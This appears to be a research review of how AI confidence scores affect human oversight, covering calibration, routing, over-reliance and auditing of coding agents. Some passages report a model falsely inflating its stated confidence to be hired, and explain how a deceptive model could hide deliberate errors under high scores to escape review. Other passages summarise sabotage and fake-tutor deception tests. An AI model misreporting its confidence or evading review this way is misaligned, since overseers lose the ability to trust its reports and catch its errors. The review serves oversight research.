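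People were still fairly selective, using 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The documents probably explain most of this selectivity, since 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Some participants also read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, but this did not change how often they used its verdicts.

### How often current models express doubt

A model can place its hedges well only if it is usually less sure when it is wrong and shows it. Tests from 2026 suggest that models often do neither. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without naming its subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

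The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the rest (64% compared with 40%), but a person who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three-quarters of the errors. The wording was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an area under the curve of 0.56).

A model that answers an incomplete question has to guess what the question is about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer these questions about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, but they did not hedge these errors significantly more often than errors on complete questions. The test may understate what the models can do, because the researchers told them to answer concisely and turned their reasoning off or down to the lowest setting.

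OpenAI's models also rarely expressed doubt in the puzzle game. Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 hedged in fewer than 1% of their replies. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%.

GPT-4.1 was much better calibrated when the researchers asked it directly how confident it was. The probabilities it computed while choosing a piece averaged 97%, although it was right only 53% of the time. When it had to state how likely each piece was to be the right one, its average confidence in its choice was 55%. However, the two kinds of score were almost equally good at separating right choices from wrong ones (0.65 against 0.64).

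When the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. GPT-4.1 often moved its confidence from the right piece to a look-alike instead of dividing it between the two. A hedge based on the model's uncertainty would usually not warn people about these errors.

These tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Results from Del and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may also do better, at least when someone asks for their confidence.

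### Does training reward sounding sure?

Developers usually train chatbots partly by having people compare pairs of answers, then making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer confident answers, the model will learn to stop hedging. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues that argues this happens. *Consistent but Miscalibrated (2026)* also cites research finding that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

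The medical experiment shows why users' preferences could be a poor guide for training models. People who saw first-person hedges answered more questions correctly than people who saw none, but they were less willing to use the system again (2.91 against 3.25 out of 5). A developer who trained a model on such ratings would favour the version that led to more mistakes. However, the experiment didn't involve training a model, and professional raters may judge hedges differently from ordinary users.

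Preference training doesn't necessarily destroy a model's ability to estimate its own reliability. Poelitz and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that models trained this way could produce confidence statements that were better calibrated than their raw token probabilities. The training may therefore affect how a model expresses doubt unprompted more than how well it can report its confidence when prompted.

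Accuracy tests create a separate incentive. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that models learn to guess because most tests give no credit for declining to answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost one point, the guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and declining would score better. This explains why models guess but not why they guess without expressing doubt, because such a test gives "I'm not sure, but I think it's Paris" the same mark as "Paris".

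## Does confidence help people supervise AI that is more accurate than they are?

A display of low confidence is most useful to someone who has more knowledge than the AI or can find out more. People who supervise advanced AI often can do neither. A model trained on people's judgments may have more knowledge of the subject than those people do. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who can't tell from reading code a model has written whether it will run. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight, or amplified oversight when AI helps the judges.

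When an AI is more accurate overall than the people overseeing it, showing them its confidence score can help only if the score identifies the answers on which they still do better, and if they keep that advantage after seeing the AI's opinion.

### Sending the least certain answers to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such answers using 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict counted as the truth.

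The researchers also trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence score. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the score couldn't fall below 50%. The score was fairly well calibrated.

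Next, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without the AI, though they could search the web. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7%.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's score was 62% or lower, the majority vote was more accurate than the AI (71.3% versus 60.5%). Using people's answers for these 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone.

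The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, including 111 among the 280 that people checked. People cut those 111 errors to about 80. Nobody checked the other 125 or so, more than half of the total, because the routing sent people only the sentences the AI was less confident about.

The gain may also be slightly exaggerated. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these sentences, then measured its benefit on the same sentences. But a range of other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

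### Ten ways to show the AI's work

Until then, people had not seen any of the AI's output. Jain and colleagues next tested whether seeing it could help people with the uncertain sentences, and which parts to show. They ran new sessions with ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the output. Everyone rated sentences on which the AI's score was 75% or lower, and the main analysis covered the same 280 sentences as before.

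"Evidence" here means quotations with links to their sources, and "judgment" means the AI's verdict. Confidence appeared as a label with a percentage, such as "low (65%)", and participants could read the percentage as the chance that the verdict was right. In the debate display, participants saw one AI-generated argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

The table compares each group's accuracy with that of the group without help. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences.

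| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | (71.3% correct) | (61.5% correct) |
| Search results | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and evidence | Better | No clear difference |
| Debate | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear difference |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear difference |
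| Judgment | Better | No clear difference |
| Judgment and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | Better | Worse |

Search results with evidence were the only display that raised accuracy across all 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. People who saw this display were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI got right and 64.0% of those it got wrong, a slight improvement even when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues call it the only display that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. Three other displays also fit that description if only statistically significant changes count, but accuracy with those three fell somewhat when the AI was wrong, and the study may have been too small to confirm the drop.

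The evidence may have helped because, even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from a useful source, someone who sees only the quotation might still draw the right one.

The displays with the most information produced the largest gains when the AI was right and the largest losses when it was wrong, and these roughly cancelled out. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgment, they correctly rated 86% of the sentences it got right. On the sentences it got wrong, their odds of a correct rating were about half those of people without help.

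### Did the confidence score cause the over-reliance?

Showing a judgment with a confidence score produced significant over-reliance (*p* = .042), while showing the judgment alone did not. That doesn't mean the two displays differed significantly from each other, so we can't conclude from the table that adding a confidence score makes a harmless judgment harmful.

When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct rating among people who saw its judgment and confidence were 0.70 times those of people without help (plausible range about 0.50 to 0.99). For people who saw only the judgment, the figure was somewhere between 0.71 and 0.84. Adding confidence may therefore have made almost no difference, and even the largest gap these figures allow could easily be due to chance.

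The *p*-value is weak evidence because the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group. Even if none of the displays had any effect, there would be roughly a one in three chance that at least one comparison would fall below .05. The overall benefit of showing evidence (*p* = .023) is uncertain for the same reason. The over-reliance with the two fullest displays is much better supported (*p* < .001).

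Those two displays can be compared directly because they differed only in whether they included confidence. Compared with the unassisted group, people's odds of a correct rating when the AI was wrong were 0.53 times as high with the score and 0.46 times as high without it. When the AI was right, people were correct 84% of the time with the score and 86% without it. Seeing the low score may have made people slightly less willing to follow the AI, as it should, but the differences are too small to tell.

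The experiment does show that a low score doesn't prevent over-reliance. On the 280 sentences, the AI's confidence was never above 62%, and the screen showed several warnings that the AI could be wrong. People still followed its wrong verdicts too often. They may have taken 60% as a mild endorsement, although it is only a little better than chance on an accurate-or-inaccurate question. They also had no high scores for comparison, because they were not shown the AI's confident answers.

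The usual picture of automation bias as a way to save effort doesn't fit these results well. People spent longer on each sentence with every AI display than without help, and displays with a confidence score seemed to take longer still. In a separate test, the researchers doubled people's hourly pay if they rated at least 80% of sentences correctly, but people who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgment still over-relied on the AI.

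### Practised raters

Combining routing with the evidence display gave the best overall result. Jain and colleagues collected more ratings of the 280 uncertain sentences so that they could again use a majority vote. People who saw the evidence got 84.5% of these sentences right, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked without help.

However, people from the earlier experiments could take part in this one, and some had become better at the task. In a later round with practised participants, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and the benefit of seeing the evidence had almost disappeared.

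| Who decided the 280 uncertain sentences, in the later round | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| People without help | 90.3% |
| People with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| People with evidence, reasoning and judgment | 89.3% |
| People with all of these and confidence | 88.9% |

Practice alone could therefore account for about half of the earlier two-point gain. The comparison is rough because the later round had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority vote less reliable.

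In the second round, individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was significantly lower with the full display with confidence (70.0%) than without any help (74.1%). The full display without confidence did not lower accuracy significantly. But the routed results with and without the score differ by only 0.4 percentage points, or about eight sentences, and in the first round the display with confidence had looked slightly less harmful than the one without. Together, the two rounds give no reliable evidence that the score itself made people more or less accurate.

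A plausible explanation for the overall change is that practised people had less to gain from the AI's correct verdicts but just as much to lose from its wrong ones. They still did better than the AI on the uncertain sentences in every version, so routing those sentences to them still helped.

### Smaller gains from routing on other tasks

Fact-checking may be an unusually good task for routing. Xu and colleagues, in a project Jain directed, tested routing on a much wider mix of questions, including comprehension of long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, factual searches and transcripts of AI systems that might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers also collected answers from 420 people, who could use the internet.

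The researchers used 40% of the 1,586 questions analysed to calibrate the scores and choose cut-offs, then measured accuracy on the other 952. This avoids the problem with the cut-off in the DeepMind study. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the 952 questions, and the majority vote among people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone.

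Three of those four were factual searches, the task most like the one in the DeepMind study. Routing raised accuracy on these from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost exactly the gain that Jain and colleagues found. It did not raise accuracy on most of the other tasks.

A perfect routing rule would have used people's answers on the 8.9% of questions where only they were right, reaching about 78% accuracy. The confidence-based rules nearly always kept the AI's answer and gained only 0.4 points, about a twentieth of what was possible. That gain is also statistically indistinguishable from zero, since a study of this size would detect a true effect that small only about 5% of the time.

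Xu and colleagues also gave people help with the questions on which the AI was least confident. One display showed the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. It rose by 17 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5 points on those it had answered wrongly, though the 5-point gain could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

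The display had no confidence score, but people may have treated the order of its suggestions as one. They tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

These participants were not experts, and experts might know enough to correct more of the AI's errors on subjects such as chemistry. A stronger AI than GPT-5-mini would probably leave even fewer errors for non-experts to correct.

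### Confidence when the task is to spot deception

The deception tasks most closely resemble what overseers of advanced AI may have to do. People and GPT-5-mini read transcripts of other AI systems at work and judged whether the behaviour was suspicious. In one set, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get the user to click a suspicious link, run hidden code or find someone's email address. In another, called SHADE-Arena, an agent carried out an ordinary office task while secretly doing something harmful, such as leaking information. In the third, an assistant argued for false answers to factual questions. Each set also included harmless transcripts.

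GPT-5-mini's confidence scores were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones here, although they did so quite well on the questions where the model was least confident overall (an area under the curve of 0.81). Xu and colleagues tried 19 ways of computing the score and 20 recalibrated versions on the 306 deception transcripts, and none did noticeably better.

The problem was worst on SHADE-Arena, where GPT-5-mini was right only 59.4% of the time but remained highly confident. Calling every transcript suspicious would have been right 67% of the time, because 71 of the 106 contained successful sabotage. People were not a dependable backup either, since their majority vote was right on only 42% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts in the test set.

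However, people and the AI caught different threats. With the fake tutor, people noticed when it tried to get a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links. In the office tasks, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, and the AI was better at spotting a wrong amount hidden among routine steps. The type of threat might therefore be a better guide than confidence to whether a person or the AI should judge a case, although the researchers noticed these patterns only after looking at the errors.

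In a second form of help, confidence ratings can direct people to the wrong tasks. The AI broke each question into smaller tasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer. The screen marked confident answers with a green badge and highlighted uncertain ones in orange for a person to complete. The AI then combined all the answers into a final one.

This worked fairly well for factual searches that involved several steps. It failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the low-confidence test set, although people without help had judged 9 of them correctly and the AI alone had judged 14 correctly. For example, the AI divided a conversation with the fake gardening tutor into ten tasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of the tasks was to check whether the tutor was trying to trick the user. On average, fewer than one in twenty of the tasks for such conversations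 went to a person. The AI's confidence in its gardening answers may have been justified, but it was irrelevant to whether the tutor was deceptive.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people more time, but that didn't help them outperform the AI. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

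Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, updated their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The AI answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", so in effect every answer came with the same vague statement of confidence.

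After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they had the list of questions, which was no better than accepting every answer from the AI. They had also become more confident in the AI's answers. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use, but on average it still made them trust the wrong answers more.

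Participants' explanations suggest why. Many looked for something that contradicted the AI and became more confident when they didn't find it. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

How much a failed search for errors should reassure someone depends on how good they are at finding errors. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and that research turns up an apparent contradiction for 10% of its right answers. If an expert would also find one for 80% of its wrong answers, then finding nothing raises the odds that the AI is right to 3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 13.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%. If a novice would find one for only 20% of the wrong answers, finding nothing raises the odds to about 3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 3.4 to 1, or 77%, so a novice who becomes as confident as the expert is far too confident.

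These participants were novices in difficult fields, and the list of research questions didn't make up for their lack of expertise. Subject experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions the AI got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but difficult material could also explain some of the rise. Even an open-minded reader might think a web page on hearsay law supports the wrong answer. The main comparison can't separate the two explanations because everyone except ten people who worked without AI saw the AI's answer before doing their research.

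The experiment also didn't test individual confidence scores, and a low score might have led people to search harder for contradictions. But the DeepMind participants still over-relied on the AI's judgment when they saw low scores and had access to the web.

An extended version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*) describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people could question an AI, GPT-3.5, instead of doing research. The AI's original answers were right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept those answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, though these participants seemed to do better on the questions the AI had got wrong.

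These results are less encouraging than those of an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who reached the right answer had taken fewer turns on average (4.5 against 5.6). The researchers suspect that people answered when they already knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. People would then be using their own confidence to decide when to rely on the model, which stops helping once the model knows everything they do. The evidence is indirect, because harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations.

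### A model with a reason to mislead

In the earlier experiment, some people caught the AI's mistakes by asking questions until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would probably fail against a model good at deception. A confidence score that comes from the model itself has the same weakness.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies what happens to such a score when the model gains from being trusted. In the game, a user can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to do it. A completed task is worth 1. If she does it herself, she always succeeds but spends effort worth 0.5. The agent charges 0.1 whether or not it succeeds, so hiring it is better than doing the task herself only if its chance of success is above 60%. The agent observes whether that chance is 85% or 15%, then reports one of these numbers to the user.

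The researchers prove that always reporting the true chance of success is never a stable outcome when the agent's report affects its pay. Suppose the user believes that all reports are honest. An honest agent that reports an 85% chance of success still fails 15% of the time, so the user will blame any failure on bad luck. The agent therefore has a reason to lie, because it can claim 85% on a hopeless task, collect the fee, and lose none of the user's trust.

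The researchers then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the agent's place. They told it its true chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. It claimed 85% on 56% of the tasks where its chance was 15%. When its chance was 85%, it nearly always reported that figure.

Suppose 50 of 100 tasks are easy for this model and 50 are hard. Its displayed confidence will be 85% on about 49 of the easy tasks and 28 of the hard ones. It will successfully complete about 46 of those 77 tasks, or 60%. A user who relies on the model when it shows 85% confidence will therefore do no better than if she did the work herself.

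In a more realistic test, the model answered mathematics questions and estimated its own confidence. The researchers asked each question once normally and once as part of the game.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence on right answers minus that on wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy of answers scored 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

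The second row is the most worrying for an overseer. People can learn to discount scores that are too high, as participants did in the experiment by Li and Steyvers. But if a model gives its good and bad answers similar scores, discounting the scores won't help people tell those answers apart. In the simpler version of the game, Arghal and colleagues calculated that the model's false reports would deprive a trusting user of 68% of the benefit of working with an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model's reports were false could recover less than a third of that loss.

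The experiment shows that a model can distort its confidence when it has a reason to, but it doesn't show that models do so in ordinary use. The researchers told the model that it was a "strategic" agent whose report did not have to match the truth, and they used a formula to simulate the user. But the model also exaggerated less than was to its advantage because it underestimated how readily the user would trust it, so a model that predicted the user's trust better might have exaggerated more.

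An agent might also understate its confidence to avoid being tested, since the user finds out whether it would have succeeded only if she hires it. In the researchers' analysis, this benefits the agent only if the user thinks that honest agents are in the minority. The experiment found almost no understatement.

If confidence-based routing sends people only the low-scoring outputs, a deceptive model has an incentive to give its deliberate errors high scores. Its record could still look excellent if it scored everything else honestly. Suppose a model marks 1,000 outputs as 99% certain, and they would otherwise contain only one error. It could add nine deliberate errors that nobody would review, and its scores would be perfectly calibrated because 99% of the outputs would still be right.

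The DeepMind study measured its AI's confidence by how often many runs agreed, rather than asking the AI to report it, so the AI could not simply state a false number. But a model that gave the same deceptive answer every time would still score 100% confidence.

Checking everything is also difficult. UK AISI points out that someone auditing such a model would probably find that nearly all its outputs were fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch a rare failure. It lists this as an open problem in its agenda. UK AISI also asks whether non-experts could learn to recognise an untrustworthy answer from an expert AI, possibly with tools that examine the model's internal workings instead of relying on what it reports.

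## How should confidence be used in supervising AI assistants and agents?

A developer can show the overseer a confidence score, use it only in the background, or change when and how it appears. Some evidence supports each option, but each fails in a different way.

### Routing cases without showing the score

Using an AI's confidence to decide what people review can work even if nobody sees the score. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, sending people the sentences the AI was least certain about raised accuracy, although those people saw nothing from the AI.

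*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with an experiment in which twenty people solved ten picture puzzles while seeing an AI's answer and its probability for every option. The AI was right on six. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI's answer had been final whenever its top probability was much higher than the next one, and the person had decided the rest.

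| | People decide every puzzle | AI decides when confident |
|---|---|---|
| AI's right answers kept | 75.8% | 95.0% |
| AI's wrong answers corrected | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 60.5% | 69.5% |

Routing only low-confidence cases to people would have raised accuracy by stopping them from overruling right answers, but they would also have corrected fewer wrong ones. The method takes little human effort, since people review fewer cases. Its weakness is that nobody reviews the errors the AI makes with high confidence.

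Routing can also reveal a score that designers wanted to hide. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a worklist that showed radiologists which examinations the AI had tagged as normal, with a separate tab for reading these quickly one after another. Some radiologists read all the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because it was easier to discuss suspicious cases with colleagues who used the same viewer. The researchers had to change their analysis because of this habit. The tag also gave radiologists an expectation before they opened the image.

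A variant called selective prediction lets a person judge every case but hides the AI's output on some of them, usually the uncertain ones. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested this on clinicians, who first handled three patient cases alone and then worked with an AI that either always gave a prediction or sometimes withheld it. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, according to the paper's full title. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as mild reassurance, much as radiologists do with an unmarked film.

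### Asking for a judgment before the advice appears

Designers can also make people think before they accept the AI's advice, using features that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In the best-known test, Buçinca and colleagues (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time.

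Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The main analysis combined the last three designs.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Extra step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
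| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The extra step cut over-reliance by a quarter, but overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was wrong, people with it still did much worse than people without it. The AI was wrong on 3 of every 12 meals, so the averages imply that accuracy on the other 9 fell from about 72% to 67%, apparently because people had also become more sceptical of good suggestions. They also found the designs with an extra step more complex.

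The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that judging first works better than a simple delay. Some of the people who got suggestions immediately also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and they did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

In the veterinary experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's advice took no extra time, but they agreed less with both right and wrong advice. They rarely revised their first answer, rated the AI as less useful, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings. In the Milan mammography experiment, judging first gave almost no protection against wrong advice.

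People can't easily do the work first when the AI's output is a long report or a plan with many steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested asking them questions instead. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, and the researchers had planted errors in three of the tasks. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, and a third did both. A control group had no questions.

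Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. But over-reliance in that group was significantly lower only when compared with the group given "what if" questions, not when compared with the control group. A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, is hard to interpret. In it, questions about assumptions lowered the odds of accurate feedback compared with no questions. Feedback was also more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, which is the opposite of the raw results. The researchers may have coded the outcome in reverse, which would mean the questions helped.

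### Scores on request and zones

Asking people to click for the AI's opinion is a lighter version of the same idea. It helped some readers of mammograms, but it can't alert anyone to a problem they haven't noticed. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people rated their confidence in an answer from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's. Each extra point lowered the odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%. This suggests that people who are sure of a wrong answer, who most need the AI's opinion, would probably not click to see it.

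A designer can instead replace the percentage with a few zones, each tied to an action. The three-zone mammography display did this, and its users found far more cancers than users of standard AI. With zones, people don't have to work out what 70% means for their decision, but someone has to choose the boundaries, and boundaries that suit one clinic may not suit another where the disease is more common. Zones also hide the difference between a case just inside the reassuring zone and one far inside it. If people take that zone as permission to relax, they will catch few of the errors there.

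### Helping people judge their own confidence

Whether someone should follow an AI that is 80% confident depends on how likely their own answer is to be right, and people often misjudge that. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of correcting this: asking people to consider why their answer might be wrong, asking them to treat it as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Without any AI involved, considering why they might be wrong and getting feedback each made people's confidence more accurate. Considering why they might be wrong was more demanding, and people liked it less.

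In a later study with AI advice, calibrating people's self-confidence improved their performance and reduced under-reliance, but it did not reduce over-reliance. This would make sense if most people start out overconfident. Suppose someone feels 90% sure of their answers but is right 65% of the time, and an AI disagrees with 80% confidence. Before calibration, they keep their own answer. Afterwards they switch to the AI's answer, which is usually the right choice, but they also accept its mistakes. The method therefore suits a person who wants the best average result more than one whose job is to catch errors. The feedback used for calibration also requires cases with known answers.

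### Auditing confident outputs

Routing and zones both leave high-scoring outputs with little or no review. An organisation can partly make up for this by having people check a random sample of those outputs.

An audit is mainly for measuring the error rate, since it will find only a few of the errors. In the earlier example, 40 of 800 answers marked 95% were wrong. An audit of 80 of them would find about 4 errors and leave 36. But if the auditors found 12 errors, the organisation would know that the 95% score was far too high and could send more of these answers for review.

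The sample has to be larger when errors are rarer. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 300 has only about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99³⁰⁰), so an error-free sample of that size is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take an error-free sample of about 3,000.

These figures assume that auditors notice every error. If they notice only half, they will find no errors in a sample of 300 about 22% of the time when the true error rate is 1%. Auditors should at least not be shown the confidence score, because seeing it could make them check less carefully. They should also assess how harmful each error is, not just count errors, because a model can hide a few deliberate ones without spoiling its calibration.

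### Planting known errors

An organisation can plant errors to find out what share of them people catch. If auditors catch half of the planted errors and find 4 real ones, a reasonable estimate is that the sample contained about 8 real errors. Airport security uses a similar method called threat image projection, which inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners whether they caught them. This measures each screener's performance and gives them practice at spotting weapons, which they almost never see in real bags.

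Anthropic tested how carefully people review the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic changed the text of one permission request in each session to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage.

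Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The experiment supported a product change that Anthropic wanted to make, and the testers had less at stake than usual because they weren't working on their own code. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers, since those who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click. Still, even 17% is very low for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

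Planted errors have several drawbacks. The system must prevent them from taking effect, and reviewing them takes time. If they look different from real errors, people will learn to spot only the planted ones. They can also distort what people learn about a confidence score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs marked 99% are wrong, and the organisation adds 20 planted errors with the same score. Overseers will find that about 97% of these outputs are right and may trust the score too little. Telling overseers which errors were planted, after they have made their decisions, should reduce this problem.

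### Approval requests that people click through

The low catch rate in the experiment fits how people use coding agents at work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission requests. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

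If 99.9% of commands are safe, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence, because the right response to a planted command was always to refuse it.

Experienced users seem to give agents more autonomy but interrupt them more often. The Decoder reports Anthropic data showing that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of steps at which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This strategy works for problems users can see, but an agent could leak a password without the user noticing.

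Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. A sensible design would ask for approval less often and save it for larger decisions like these.

A confidence score is a poor way to choose which actions need approval, because an agent can be very confident that a command will work even when it would delete the wrong database. How much damage the action could do and whether anyone can undo it matter more. Auto mode roughly follows this approach, blocking actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

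The automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### How well agents predict their own success

A long task also makes a single confidence score harder to interpret. If an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is only about 61% (0.99⁵⁰), assuming the mistakes are independent. An overseer who sees 99% beside every step could easily approve all of them. A score of 61% for the whole task would be less misleading, but it wouldn't show which step to check.

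Agents are also bad at estimating that overall figure. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, seeing only the task and the existing code, and again after reading the finished work. In a further version, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

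| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The agents' predicted success rates were two to three and a half times their actual rates, and their estimates were little better than chance at separating successes from failures. Estimates made before the work seemed slightly more informative than those made after it, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution raises an agent's confidence. The difference wasn't statistically significant for any single model.

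Newer, stronger models have since replaced these and probably succeed at more of the tasks. That would shrink the gap between predicted and actual success, even if they are no better at recognising their failures.

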